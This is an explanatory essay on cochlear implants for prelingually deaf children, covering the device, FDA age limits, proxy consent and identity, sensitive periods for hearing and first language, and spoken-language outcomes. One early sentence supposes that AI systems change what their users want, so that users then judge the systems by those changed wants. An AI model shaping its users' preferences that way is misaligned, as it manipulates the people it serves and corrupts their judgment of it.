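# Consent and identity when cognitive technology shapes people before they can choose: cochlear implants in deaf children and AI that forms its users' preferences

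## What is a cochlear implant, and why is the decision made before the child can take part?

A cochlear implant is an electronic device that gives a sense of sound to people who are deaf or severely hard of hearing. A surgeon places part of it in the inner ear, where it stimulates the hearing nerve with small electric currents. The rest sits on the outside of the head. Adults who have lost their hearing can decide for themselves whether to have the operation. Prelingual deafness is present at birth or begins before a child has learned to speak. Children with this kind of deafness tend to benefit most from the device when they get it in infancy or soon after, so their parents decide.

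That decision influences which language a child grows up using, who they spend their childhood with and how they see themselves. Doctors, ethicists and deaf people have argued about it for more than thirty years. Part of the argument is medical, but part applies to any technology that shapes people before they can choose it. AI systems raise a similar problem because using them can change what people want, and people may then judge the systems by those changed wants.

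### From sound to nerve signal

In ordinary hearing, sound waves move the eardrum, and three small bones pass the movement on to the cochlea, a fluid-filled spiral in the inner ear. About 15,000 hair cells there turn the movement into signals in the auditory nerve. Hair cells near the entrance of the spiral respond to high pitches and those near its far end to low ones, so the brain identifies pitch partly by which nerve fibres are active. Deafness from birth usually comes from a fault in the cochlea, often hair cells that are missing or do not work. The auditory nerve can often still carry signals.

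A hearing aid makes sounds louder but still relies on the hair cells, and if too few of them work, extra volume does little. A cochlear implant bypasses them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes the signal's route in the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for a system made by the Austrian company MED-EL:

1. A microphone picks up sound, and a processor worn on the ear or scalp analyses it. Following a programmed rule (the "speech coding strategy"), the processor works out how each electrode in the inner ear should fire.
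2. The processor sends these instructions to a coil, which a magnet holds against the scalp. The coil passes both the instructions and the power through intact skin, so no wire has to cross it.
3. Electronics under the skin decode the instructions and send pulses to a row of electrodes that the surgeon has threaded into the cochlea.
4. The pulses make the auditory nerve fire, and the brain learns to treat the resulting pattern as sound.

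A cochlear implant provides much coarser sound than ordinary hearing. The Nucleus 22, which the FDA approved for children in 1990, had 22 channels in place of the cochlea's thousands of hair cells. The NIDCD, the US government's research institute on deafness and communication disorders, describes the result as "a useful representation of sounds" rather than normal hearing, and stresses that people need time and a good deal of therapy to make sense of it. Results also vary a lot between people. The FDA lists several factors that affect them, including age at surgery, how long the person has been deaf, the number of surviving nerve cells and the quality of support afterwards. Some children cannot use the device at all because their cochlea never developed or the fault is in the nerve itself.

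According to *Making a decision about cochlear implants*, a guide for parents from the National Deaf Children's Society (NDCS), a British charity, the operation usually takes one to two hours per ear under general anaesthetic, and most children go home the same day. Afterwards, the child needs frequent appointments at first, daily equipment checks and lifelong visits to tune the device. Families can replace the outer processor as technology improves, and a child can always take it off, but replacing the inner part requires another operation.

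Serious complications are uncommon. The FDA lists loss of the child's remaining hearing, facial nerve injury, meningitis and device failure among the possible harms. *Safety and Early Outcomes of Cochlear Implantation of Nucleus Devices in Infants* covers 133 children who had surgery at 9 to 11 months at five centres in the United States and Canada. Eleven had a major complication, meaning one that required a further procedure or a hospital stay, and all of these resolved.

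### The children and their families

Profound deafness affects between 4 and 11 of every 10,000 children. A profoundly deaf child typically hears nothing quieter than about 90 decibels, roughly the noise of a food blender, and cannot pick up speech by listening. Milder losses are more common. US newborn screening in 2017 found hearing loss of any degree in about 17 of every 10,000 babies.

About nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents. Most of these parents know no sign language when their child is diagnosed, and many have never known a deaf person well. In most cultural groups, children usually get their language and community from their parents, but most deaf children who join a signing community find it outside the family.

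Written with a small d, "deaf" describes hearing loss, while "Deaf" describes people who belong to a signing community and its culture. Most people who lose their hearing in old age are deaf but not Deaf. In *Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market*, Sorkin (2013) describes the American Deaf community as people who use American Sign Language and regard deafness as an important part of their self-identity. Sorkin has used an implant since 1992 and was then running an organisation that promotes them, but this description is not partisan.

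Sign languages are full languages with their own vocabulary and grammar, not gestures that stand in for the local spoken language. British and American Sign Language, for example, are different languages, although English is the main spoken language in both countries. Deaf babies whose parents sign to them babble with their hands, then produce first signs and later combinations of signs, on a timetable much like that of speech. Parents who turn down an implant are therefore not necessarily turning down language, but they do have to make sure their child is exposed to a language they may not yet know themselves.

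The number of people with cochlear implants is uncertain. Broad Institute's *2026 Merkin Prize in Biomedical Technology awarded to pioneers* (2026) reports more than a million users worldwide, and *Equitable access to cochlear implants* dates the millionth recipient to 2021 or 2022, though the million is probably a round number. The NIDCD's most recent count, from December 2019, was lower, at about 736,900 devices, including some 65,000 in American children and 118,100 in American adults. That count relies on manufacturers' reports and overstates the number of people, because surgeons have commonly given children an implant in each ear since about 2010.

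Access to cochlear implants is very uneven. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 2.5% of the world's profoundly deaf people, adults and children together, had an implant in 2019. This is a rough estimate based on patchy national data, and the first author works for the implant maker MED-EL. Yet the same article cites earlier work in which uptake among children approached 100% in some countries. Sorkin put it at about half of eligible children in the United States in 2013, compared with about 90% in the United Kingdom and the Flemish part of Belgium. In the high-uptake countries, implantation is close to the default for hearing parents of a deaf child, and those who decline it are expected to explain why.

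### How the decision moved into infancy

The FDA approves each manufacturer's device separately, so "the minimum age" in the United States means the lowest age for which any device is approved. The agency approved the Nucleus 22 for children on 27 June 1990, according to the approval record *Implant, Cochlear*, and Henkel (2013), in *History of the Cochlear Implant*, gives the starting age as two years. Henkel says the minimum fell to 18 months in 1998, but the FDA made that decision on 28 December 1997, according to a supplement to *Implant, Cochlear*. The minimum fell to 12 months in 2000 and to 9 months in 2020.

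On 26 November 2025 the FDA approved MED-EL's system for children from seven months old, provided that those under one have profound hearing loss in both ears. In April 2026 MED-EL (2026) described its system as the only one approved for infants that young. In a July 2026 approval letter, the FDA (2026) still set a minimum age of 12 months for children deaf in both ears who receive the Advanced Bionics system. MED-EL already had broader approvals outside the United States.

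Some children have had surgery earlier than these limits allowed, and others much later. Some North American centres were operating on babies of 9 to 11 months from 2012, eight years before the FDA approved that age. *Association of Socioeconomic Characteristics With Receipt of Pediatric Cochlear Implantations in California* found that the median age at surgery among 182 children in 2018 was three years. Some of these children's hearing had probably worsened after birth, so the figure overstates the delay for children born deaf. Later surgery is also common in more recent data. In *The German cochlear implant registry*, about 21% of the children had surgery in their first year, when the German guideline recommends it for children born deaf. *Comparison of simultaneous bilateral CI surgery vs. sequential CI surgery* reports that 30% of 132 children who had surgery between 2019 and 2024 were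 12 months old or younger, and the youngest was six months.

The current consensus favours surgery before 12 months of age for children with severe to profound hearing loss in both ears, according to *Predictors of Rehabilitation Outcomes Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation*. This is because the young brain has sensitive periods, when it needs a particular kind of input to develop typically.

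Early surgery also depends on early diagnosis, and diagnosis changed at about the same time as the age limits. Parents once commonly discovered deafness when a toddler did not start talking. In 1997 American hospitals screened an estimated 7.5% of babies by the age of one month; ten years later, Sorkin reports, they screened 97%. Many parents now learn within weeks of the birth that their child is deaf, and soon afterwards hear that the best time to act is within the year.

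Doctors began giving children implants this early before the evidence for doing so had arrived. In *Ethics for the Pediatrician*, John Lantos, a paediatrician and bioethicist, argues that cochlear implants came into use in children without adequate study, since rigorous long-term data were lacking despite promising early trials and FDA approval. He notes that doctors adopted supplemental oxygen and steroids for the lungs of premature babies in much the same way.

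Researchers have since followed many implanted children for years, so the criticism is weaker for a family deciding today. But regulators still ask for short-term evidence. To support the 2025 approval, MED-EL supplied data on 38 young children whom researchers had followed from before surgery and on 209 whose medical records they had reviewed. The main measure of success was how far each child had progressed from their own starting point 12 months after the device was switched on. A year is long enough to find out whether a baby responds to sound, but not how well the child will use language at ten, let alone what they will think of the decision at twenty-five.

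### Consent without the person concerned

In medicine, consent is a person's permission for something to be done to them, given when they understand what is proposed, can weigh it and are free to refuse. Proxy consent is permission that one person, usually a parent, gives on behalf of another who cannot consent. Assent is a child's agreement, which doctors seek when the child can understand something of the choice but cannot legally consent.

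Older children can take part in the decision. The NDCS guide quotes Lewis, 13, who decided on implants after talking through life with them with his parents. It also quotes Daisy, 12, whose parents were offered implants for her when she was a few months old. They left the choice to her, and so far she has preferred her hearing aids. Some Deaf people have urged all parents to wait until the child can choose. Daisy and Lewis both got some use from hearing aids in the meantime, though, and a child who gets none would have to wait without that help.

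A baby of seven months can neither consent nor assent. Even the tests of whether the baby needs an implant depend on other people's observations. Clinicians compare the baby's reactions with electrical recordings, and parents fill in a questionnaire about how their child responds to sound. The standard language of patient choice fits this situation poorly. The FDA's summary says patients may choose lipreading or sign language instead of a device and advises them to pick the treatment that best meets their "expectations and lifestyle", but for the youngest children it covers, these are the parents' expectations and lifestyle.

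Saying that parents choose their child's identity is ambiguous, because "identity" has at least three meanings. Philosophers often use it to mean being the same individual over time. An implant does not change identity in this sense. The baby is the same individual before and after surgery, and could have grown up with or without the implant. This matters ethically because the decision can make that child better or worse off. Selecting an embryo to avoid inherited deafness is different, because it determines which child will exist.

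People also use "identity" to mean a person's character and self-understanding, such as what they care about and how they would describe themselves. It can also mean belonging to a group, which depends partly on whether other members accept them. An implant can affect both, but not always together. One teenager might wear implants all day, sign fluently and call themselves Deaf, while another speaks well and still feels out of place among hearing classmates. When people object that an implant changes who a child is, they generally mean the child's character or belonging.

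Two mothers in the NDCS guide show how hard it is to settle the matter by appealing to the child's wishes. Jennie, whose daughter Olive has implants, went ahead because she wanted Olive "to have that choice when she's older". Jes, whose daughter Kaya signs, worries that parents rush into surgery before the child can express a preference. Both want the child to have a say, yet they reached opposite decisions. Whatever parents decide, the child who eventually forms a view about it will have grown up with languages, friends and experiences that partly resulted from that decision.

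## What becomes irreversible when a child is implanted early, and what when the family waits?

Both early implantation and waiting can close off options for a child. Surgeons can remove an implant, and the child can take off the outer processor at any time, but a brain that has gone without sound for years does not respond to an implant as an infant's does. How much each choice closes off depends on the operation itself, any hearing left in the ear, the development of the auditory cortex (the part of the brain that processes sound) and the child's first language.

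### The operation and the device

Surgeons can usually replace an implant that fails. *Three decades of cochlear implant failure and multiple reimplantation* (Alsughayer, Hamed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 3,777 implant operations at a centre in Riyadh between 1993 and 2024. The implant failed in 91 cases (2.4%), usually because the device malfunctioned and sometimes because of infection or another medical problem. Surgeons put a new device into the same ear in 80 of these cases and removed the implant without replacing it in the other 11. Patients who received a replacement heard about as well with the new device as with the first, detecting sounds at about 32 decibels on average, compared with 34 before. Eight of them later needed a third device, and two of those needed a fourth.

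The 2.4% figure probably underestimates a baby's lifetime risk. The Riyadh total includes recent operations, whose devices have had little time to fail, and one patient there needed a replacement after more than 25 years. *Retrospective cohort study analyzing temporal bone cortical thickness and perioperative complication rate* cites earlier research with repeat surgery rates of 4.6% to 8.7%. A child who gets an implant at nine months may want to use it for eighty years. In *Causes and Challenges Regarding Explantation and Reimplantation in Pediatric Cochlear Implant Surgery*, Gheorghe, Dumitru and Zamfir-Chiru-Anton (2025) expect that some children will need more than one repeat operation.

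Removing an implant does not return the ear to its earlier state. Gheorghe and colleagues describe 440 operations by one surgeon in Bucharest. In every child who came back for a replacement, the surgeon found new bone around the implant, and he or she removed the old device intact only twice. The electrode also leaves a channel of scar tissue inside the cochlea. The next electrode has to pass through this channel, and damage to its opening can make that impossible. One of the Bucharest patients asked to have a working implant removed because they hardly used it, so a person can reverse the decision in that sense, but it takes another operation.

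Infants face some extra short-term risks. In *Safety and Early Outcomes of Cochlear Implantation of Nucleus Devices in Infants*, about three in ten babies had adverse events, most of them minor. Small babies tended to get cold during surgery, and heat from the drill could temporarily injure the facial nerve.

### Hearing left in the ear

Threading an electrode into the cochlea can destroy hair cells that still work, and these do not grow back. Most of the evidence comes from adults. In *Longitudinal study of hearing preservation and electrocochleography after cochlear implantation in adults*, Schleich, Galvin and colleagues (2025) report that 23.5% of their patients had lost all their remaining hearing a year after surgery. *Hearing preservation in cochlear implant recipients* reports that among adults who could hear some low-pitched sound before the operation, 34% lost all of that hearing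 and 10% kept it completely.

Hearing that survives the operation may still fade. According to *Interaural correlation of acoustic hearing preservation following sequential cochlear implantation*, 91% of patients still had useful low-pitched hearing in their first implanted ear after one year, but only 49% did after eleven. Some might have lost it even without surgery, since many kinds of deafness get worse over time. There is much less evidence for children. *Long-Term Preservation of High-Frequency Hearing After Cochlear Implantation in a Child* describes a 14-year-old girl who kept most of her remaining hearing for five years, but parents can't judge from a single case how likely that outcome is.

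The loss of remaining hearing is the clearest permanent harm from the operation. A profoundly deaf baby has little hearing to lose, while one who gets useful sound from hearing aids has more, and it is difficult to tell them apart early enough. *Cochlear Implantation in Infants* (Purcell, Deep and colleagues, 2021) favours surgery before 12 months but acknowledges that it is harder to confirm in infants that a child needs an implant. Waiting a few months for further testing could therefore protect a child whose hearing is better than it first seemed.

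### The sensitive period for hearing

If the brain misses the input it needs during a sensitive period, supplying that input later will not by itself make the affected circuits typical, as Lyness, Woll and colleagues explain in *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* (2013).

Researchers can track how hearing develops in the brain with electrodes on the scalp, which pick up small voltage changes after each sound. The first large positive peak is called P1. Its latency, the time from the start of the sound to the peak, reflects the delays that add up as the signal passes from one nerve cell to the next on its way to the cortex. *Neurodevelopmental Aspects and Cortical Auditory Maturation in Children with Cochlear Implants* (Pantelemon, Necula and colleagues, 2020) reports that the typical latency falls as a child grows, from about 300 milliseconds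 in newborns to 125 at three years and 50 to 70 by adulthood.

The age limits that clinicians usually quote come largely from work by Anu Sharma, Michael Dorman and their colleagues. In *A Sensitive Period for the Development of the Central Auditory System* (2002), Sharma, Dorman and Spahr played the syllable "ba" through a loudspeaker to 104 children and three adults with implants. All of them had been deaf since birth or their first year and had used the implant for at least six months. The responses of 136 hearing people, aged from about one month to 20 years, defined the normal range for each age.

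| Age at implantation | People tested | P1 latency normal for their age |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.5 years | 57 | 55 (96%) |
| 3.6 to 6.5 years | 29 | 10 (34%) |
| After 7 years | 21 | 1 (5%) |

All three groups had used their implants for about three years on average, so less practice alone does not explain the late group's delayed responses. Three people in that group still had delayed responses after eight years or more. A later study, *The influence of a sensitive period on central auditory development in children* (2005), followed 23 children implanted early or late and found that P1 developed in a fundamentally different way in those who got implants after age seven.

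The chance of a normal response seems to fall gradually over several years as age at implantation rises. Implantation is usually said to work best before about three and a half and poorly after about seven, but these limits are less firm than they sound, because Sharma and colleagues divided people into age groups after collecting the data, and several children who got implants at five or six had normal responses. Pantelemon and colleagues cite a larger sample of 245 children from the same research programme, in which about half of those implanted between 3.5 and 7 years had normal latencies.

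Families also decided when these children had surgery, and children who get implants late may differ in other ways, such as how soon anyone noticed their deafness. Animal experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the timing. The neuroscientist Andrej Kral and his colleagues studied cats deaf from birth. According to Lyness and colleagues' summary of the results, cats implanted before three months of age have a level of electrical activity in the auditory cortex comparable with a hearing cat's after five months of stimulation, but cats implanted after six months never reach that level, however much stimulation they get.

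The cat studies also suggest why. In typical development, the auditory cortex forms an excess of connections between nerve cells (synapses), and Kral, in *Plasticity with cochlear implants*, estimates that about half are later lost. Sound normally helps determine which ones survive. In deaf cats, the connections form late, and the brain then removes too many, without experience of sound to guide which it keeps. Areas that handle more complex aspects of sound also lose some of their influence over the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first arrive. That influence matters because the brain makes sense of speech partly by comparing what comes in with what it expects. A late implant can still activate the cortex, but the circuits that would interpret the signal have developed without sound.

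In hearing children, the density of synapses in the auditory cortex peaks at about age three and a half. *Visual Cross-Modal Re-Organization in Children with Cochlear Implants* points out that this coincides with the end of the best period for implantation. The timing is consistent with the cat research but does not prove that the same mechanism operates in children.

### Newer measurements

*Association between cortical auditory evoked potentials recorded directly through cochlear implants* (HabibAllah and Attias, 2026) reports P1 measurements made without scalp electrodes in 25 children and 12 adults with an implant in each ear. The researchers sent brief electrical pulses through one implant and recorded the brain's response through the other. They tested 54 ears and grouped them by age at implantation. Median P1 latency was 99 milliseconds for ears implanted before age one, 95 at one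 to two years, 98 at 2.4 to 6.5 years and 169.5 after age eight.

Only the group implanted after age eight differed significantly from the others. This supports the idea of a sensitive period, but it is not evidence that surgery at eight months is better than surgery at two years. The 2002 table cannot show this either, because it combines all children implanted before age 3.5. The case for operating in the first year of life therefore rests mainly on how well children learn language, and much less on P1.

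The comparison of the four medians also mixes age at implantation with age at testing. Nearly all the late-implanted ears belonged to people tested as adults, while most of the other ears belonged to children. Ageing cannot easily explain the gap, because P1 latency normally shortens between childhood and adulthood. Five of the adults had normal latencies, and all five had received an implant very young. But the adults with early implants were mostly around twenty, and many of the other adults were older.

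The groups also differ in years of deafness, because a person born deaf who receives an implant later spends more years without sound. Among people tested at the same age, a later implant also means fewer years of using the device. When HabibAllah and Attias included both current age and age at implantation in one statistical model, each additional year before implantation was associated with a latency about two milliseconds longer, while current age had no clear effect. That figure combines the effects of age at surgery, years of deafness and years of implant use, which the model cannot separate.

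An early implant does not guarantee typical development. *Auditory and Visual Electrophysiology of Deaf Children with Cochlear Implants* (Corina, Blau and colleagues, 2017) compared 26 children with implants and 25 hearing children, all aged about two to eight. The brain's P1 response to sound came earlier with age in the hearing children, as expected, but showed no such trend in the children with implants. Four of the children who had received an implant before age 3.5 and used it for at least eight months still had unusually late responses.

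The trend may be missing because the older children had often received their implants later. All the children under four had received theirs before the age of two, while three of the four oldest were over three when they got theirs. Later implantation could have cancelled out the benefit of being older. Corina and colleagues tested for an effect of age at implantation and found none, but an effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

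Two other small studies fall between these results and Sharma's. *Changes in P1 latencies of children with normal hearing* (Eskicioğlu, Kırkım and colleagues, 2020) found that 10 of 16 children reached the normal range within six months of starting to use an implant. *Speech-Evoked Cortical Auditory Potentials as Biomarkers of Auditory Maturation in Children* (Karatas and Durucu, 2026) found shorter latencies in children who had used their implants for longer, although as a group these children still responded more slowly than hearing children to two of three speech sounds. Early implantation makes a typical response more likely, but 55 out of 57 may be a higher success rate than most clinics should expect.

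### Can vision take over the auditory cortex?

Auditory areas of the brain that receive no sound can start to respond to sight or touch, a change researchers call cross-modal plasticity. Deaf cats, for example, locate things at the edge of their vision and detect movement better than hearing cats do. This advantage disappeared when researchers temporarily shut down particular auditory areas by cooling them, so those areas must have been contributing to vision.

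Some researchers concluded that vision competes with hearing for space in the brain and that this helps to close the sensitive period. In an early brain-scan study of 17 people who became deaf before learning to speak, those with less activity in the auditory cortex before surgery understood speech better afterwards. The proposed explanation was that vision had not yet taken over their auditory areas. Lyness and colleagues object that the people with less activity were also younger and had been deaf for less time. A follow-up study that accounted for age and length of deafness did not reproduce the result.

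More recent evidence also counts against the idea that vision permanently displaces hearing. *Against cortical reorganisation* discusses recordings from an auditory area that had come to respond to vision in deaf cats. When researchers stimulated the cats' hearing through an implant, the area responded much as it did in hearing cats, and far more of its cells reacted to sound than to sight. In *Evidence of visual crossmodal reorganization positively relates to speech outcomes*, implant users whose brains showed more of this change tended to understand speech better.

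The dispute matters to families because some implant programmes have advised against signing or lipreading before surgery, to keep the auditory cortex free for sound. Corina and colleagues tested the underlying theory by showing the children a checkerboard pattern with their implants switched off. If vision were displacing hearing, children with unusual responses to sound should also have had unusual responses to the pattern, but the two were unrelated. Responses to sound also did not differ between children with and without signing experience.

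HabibAllah and Attias mention two children with early implants who were growing up in signing environments and had delayed P1 responses and poor speech scores. Two cases are too few to tell whether signing, limited use of the implant or something else was responsible. The visual system makes some use of an idle auditory cortex, but the evidence that this harms later hearing is weak, and the evidence that signing causes such harm is even weaker.

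### A first language

Children also have a sensitive period for learning a first language, whether signed or spoken. Lyness and colleagues argue that research on implants has often confused this period with the one for hearing. Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, so a child who gets an implant at six has often spent six years without sound and without full access to any language. If the child then struggles to understand speech, the cause could be the lack of sound or the lack of language.

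The same wait can therefore have very different results, depending on whether the child has access to a language. A deaf child whose parents sign fluently acquires language on the usual timetable, even though the auditory pathway gets no stimulation. A deaf child whose parents only speak may miss part of the early period for developing both language and hearing. People can learn additional languages throughout life, but deaf adults who learned their first language late generally process it less well than people who had a language from infancy, even if they now sign every day. Parents can largely prevent this loss by giving the child an accessible language from the start, whatever they decide about surgery.

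### Waiting is irreversible too

If the parents of a profoundly deaf baby leave the choice to the child, who is ready to make it at twelve, the operation will still be available. But a child who has had no useful hearing until then has permanently lost the option the parents had, because the auditory cortex is years past the age at which it usually adapts well. An implant may make the child aware of sound, and some people who get one late do better than that, but the child is unlikely to learn easily to understand and use speech through it.

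How much a child loses by waiting depends on how long the wait is and what they can hear in the meantime. Sharma and colleagues mention several children who got implants late but had normal P1 responses, apparently because their hearing aids had already given them useful sound. A child is likely to lose much less if the family takes three months to confirm a diagnosis or meet Deaf adults than if it waits ten years for the child's own consent.

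Parents can know that both choices are irreversible without knowing which one is right. The research concerns the chances of learning spoken language easily. It cannot establish how much that ability is worth compared with the risks of surgery or with a childhood spent mainly among people who sign. Nor does it show that a child without spoken language will have a worse life.

The two choices are not equally irreversible, though. Someone implanted as a baby can stop wearing the processor and learn to sign at twenty, but someone who grew up without sound has permanently missed hearing speech in infancy. If keeping options open were all that mattered, this would favour early surgery for a child with no useful hearing. But someone who takes off the processor and learns to sign at twenty has still grown up among hearing people and missed a childhood in a signing community.

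Parents can also avoid part of the conflict by choosing an implant and signing with their child from diagnosis. The child most at risk is one whose implant works poorly and whose family put off signing because they expected the implant to work well. By the time the poor result is clear, much of the best period for learning a first language may have passed.

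## How well do children implanted early learn language, and does signing help or hinder?

Children who receive a cochlear implant early usually learn spoken language faster than they would have without it. Many still trail hearing children of the same age, some by a long way, and no one can predict with much confidence before surgery how well a particular baby will do. This uncertainty causes much of the dispute about signing. If every implant worked well, a deaf child of hearing parents could manage with speech alone, and the case for a sign language would rest mostly on culture and belonging. But some implants work poorly, so parents also have to consider what language their child will have if that happens.

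### The main cohort studies

The best-known American evidence comes from the Childhood Development after Cochlear Implantation study (CDaCI). *Spoken language development in children following cochlear implantation* (Niparko, Tobey and colleagues, 2010) followed 188 children from six US centres who got an implant before the age of five, and 97 hearing children from two preschools. The implanted children had surgery at 2.2 years on average, according to NEJM Clinician.

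The researchers tested how well the children understood and used speech over the next three years. Comprehension scores rose by 10.4 points a year, about twice the 5.4 points predicted from the children's scores before surgery. Expression scores rose by 8.4 points a year, compared with a predicted 5.8. After three years, the average implanted child was still below the level expected for their age.

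Children who had surgery younger also progressed faster. Each year earlier a child received an implant was associated with an extra 1.1 points of growth per year in comprehension, so a child implanted at age one would gain six or seven points more over three years than a child implanted at three. That is roughly seven months of progress at the average rate, on top of the head start from hearing speech sooner.

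*Learning from the longitudinal outcomes of children with hearing impairment (LOCHI) study* (Ching, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) summarises results at age five for 470 children born with hearing loss in three Australian states between 2002 and 2007. The study drew on a whole population instead of a few implant centres. All the children had hearing aids or an implant by the age of three, and those who got them earlier had better speech and language.

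The LOCHI team estimated that children implanted at 24 months scored about 21 points lower at age five than children implanted at six months, on tests where 15 points is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely children's scores normally vary). The team adjusted for nonverbal intelligence, degree of hearing loss, the mother's education, other disabilities and how the family communicated. But the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from 9 to 34 points. Newborn screening made no clear difference of its own, which suggests that early diagnosis helps mainly when treatment follows quickly.

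*Long-Term communication outcomes for children receiving cochlear implants younger than 12 months* (Dettman, Dowell and colleagues, 2016) pooled records from three Australian centres on 403 children born with severe to profound hearing loss in both ears. *20Q* (Wolfe, 2018), a review for audiologists, gives the children's vocabulary results when they started school, at about five or six.

| Age at implantation | Children | Vocabulary normal for age | Average score (100 is typical) |
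|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 151 | 81% | 99.8 |
| 13 to 18 months | 61 | 52% | 82.9 |
| After 18 months | 191 | Under 25% | 65.4 (19 to 24 months only) |

Wolfe, who sits on advisory boards for two implant makers, concludes that normal spoken language is probable for children implanted in their first year. That is true of children like those in the table, but Dettman and colleagues excluded anyone with progressive hearing loss or an additional cognitive delay. Their records run from 1990 to 2014, and surgeons rarely operated on babies early in that period, so the children implanted youngest probably had better devices and earlier diagnoses than many of the others. A vocabulary test, in which a child points to the picture that matches a spoken word, is also much easier than following a conversation in a noisy classroom.

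A smaller study from Melbourne, which Wolfe also describes, suggests why a few months could matter. The 32 children all had surgery before they were two and a half. They gained about 0.3 years of language per calendar year before the operation and 1.03 years afterwards. At those rates, a child who gets an implant at 18 months is already about a year behind, and will stay that far behind if they then progress at the ordinary rate.

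According to *Assistive Hearing Technology for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Spoken Language Learners*, the language gap with hearing children holds steady on average when children are implanted before about 18 months, but may keep growing when they are implanted later, because those children also learn more slowly once they have the device.

### Why no trial has assigned children at random

The best way to measure the effect of age would be to randomly assign babies to surgery at, say, eight months or three years. No one has done this. Most clinicians believe that waiting would permanently harm the later group, and few parents would let chance decide when their child has surgery.

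Families and doctors choose when a child gets an implant, and the factors that lead to early surgery may also help with language in other ways. Parents who pursue a diagnosis quickly, live near a clinic and can take time off for appointments may also talk more with their child or find better therapy. Other medical problems may both delay a baby's surgery and slow language learning. Researchers can adjust for the mother's education or a recorded disability, but it's hard to adjust for a parent's persistence.

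Family background is a poor explanation for the overall gain in spoken language, because a profoundly deaf child hears almost no speech without an implant. The Melbourne comparison of growth before and after surgery is further evidence against that explanation, since each child has the same parents in both periods. How much a child gains from surgery at seven months instead of eleven is much less certain, because the expected difference is small and modest differences between families could account for a good part of it.

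### The 2026 study of earlier access

In August 2026 a team led by Nancy Young at Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago published the newest large study of early implantation, which gives the clinical results behind the FDA's approval of the MED-EL system from seven months of age. HHTM's *Cochlear Implants for Children* (2026) reports that the researchers aimed for at least 75% of children to reach set targets for recognising speech or developing listening skills within 12 months of activation.

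In the group the researchers followed from before surgery, 29 of 36 children (81%) met the targets, including 21 of the 25 who had surgery before their first birthday. In the group whose medical records they reviewed, 81 of 92 (88%) met them, including 32 of 37 infants. Older children who had more remaining hearing but had got too little from hearing aids did about as well, with all six in the first group and 30 of 34 in the second meeting the targets. Fewer than 6% of participants had a serious adverse effect from the device, and the researchers found no sign that infants had more complications.

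These are good results for safety and early listening, but they are weak evidence about language. Of the 209 children whose records the researchers reviewed, 117 lacked enough data at 12 months to count towards the success rate. According to the FDA summary, MED-EL carried out the study itself and had no separate control group, so the study can't compare these children with similar infants who received implants a few months later. The prospective group also excluded children with suspected cognitive impairment.

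*Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants*, a study of 278 implanted children, shows how different a child's progress can look on different measures. For children too young for word tests, the study relied partly on a parent questionnaire called LittlEARS. The Hong Kong children's average on it rose from 17 to 32, out of a possible 35, within two years of surgery. In Melbourne, the researchers used standard scores, which compare a child with hearing children of the same age, with 100 being typical. The average there rose from 74 to 85 in two years but was 70 after three.

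The Hong Kong children had almost reached the top of their scale, while the Melbourne children were measured against hearing children whose language was growing quickly. A child's standard score can fall without any loss of words, because other children are learning faster. A parent told that implanted babies "catch up" may want to ask which kind of score the claim refers to.

### How much children vary, and why

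Averages are of only limited help to parents because children's scores vary widely. In the Chicago part of the same research, English-learning children averaged 292 on spoken language three years after surgery, up from 75 before it, with a standard deviation of 129. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one child in six scored below 163 and one in six above 421. Spanish-learning children averaged 203, with a similar spread.

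Age at surgery explains some of this variation. Niparko and colleagues also found faster progress in children who had more hearing before the operation, parents who interacted with them better, and better-off families. In a press release carried by AudiologyOnline, Niparko said the benefit of early implantation was "greatly augmented" when caregivers used language to engage the child. *Symbolic Play and Novel Noun Learning in Deaf and Hearing Children* likewise links parents' sensitivity to how well children learn new words. An implant gives a child access to speech, but people still have to talk to the child, and a child who hears poorly probably needs more talk than other children do.

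In the United States, how implanted children communicate varies greatly with family income. *Socioeconomic status found to be a major factor*, from Lurie Children's, reports that 85% of implanted children with commercial insurance communicated mainly through spoken language, compared with 33% of those eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Insurance is a rough proxy for many things, including the age at surgery and the time parents have for therapy. But the gap is wide enough that comparing groups of implanted children is risky without knowing how well off their families are.

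Other disabilities also have a large effect, and Wolfe reports that 37% of LOCHI children have at least one. Some have the same cause as the deafness. Cytomegalovirus, for example, can damage both hearing and the brain when a baby catches it before birth. *Cochlear Implant in Children with Congenital CMV Infection* followed 53 such children in Italy, and 25 of them (47%) reached a level of listening that the researchers considered functional. The typical child in this group was barely aware of everyday sounds before surgery and could understand a familiar speaker without lipreading afterwards.

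Punch and Hyde (2011), in *Communication, Psychosocial, and Educational Outcomes of Children with Cochlear Implants*, surveyed 247 parents of implanted children in eastern Australia. About four-fifths said the results had met their expectations, and about a tenth said they had not. The disappointed parents tended to be those whose children had additional conditions, particularly when these were discovered only after an early operation. Doctors often can't identify these conditions before an infant has surgery. Earlier surgery gives a child more time with sound, but families have to decide with less information about the child.

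### At school

Reading used to be the main difficulty in deaf education, but recent results are encouraging. Vanderbilt Health's *New study finds that deaf children with cochlear implants read well* (2026) describes tests of 47 children, eight years old on average, who were deaf before they learned to speak. They did poorly at telling speech sounds apart and manipulating them, which in hearing children usually predicts a severe reading disorder. Yet their reading comprehension and general language skills were often in the typical range. Their general language ability was a better predictor of how well they read than their skill with speech sounds.

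The weakness with speech sounds seems to last. *Temporal Auditory Resolution, Timed Motor Responses to Auditory Cues, and Phonological Processing* tested Swedish children aged eight or over who had received their first implant nearly eight years earlier on average. When they repeated made-up words, most got fewer consonants right than researchers have reported for hearing children of five or six. Made-up words are hard because a child can't use vocabulary or context to fill in what they missed. In mathematics, deaf children also have more trouble with word problems and reasoning than with written procedures, so the language of the task probably causes part of the difficulty.

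Everyday conversation is even harder to judge from a clinic. In Punch and Hyde's survey, 20% of parents said their child could not follow a spoken conversation in a group, compared with 48% of the 151 teachers. The teachers were not necessarily describing the same children, and classrooms are noisier than homes. The teachers also reported that about a third of the children did not make friends easily with hearing classmates. Parents filled in these surveys in 2008, before implantation in infancy became common, so children implanted more recently may do better.

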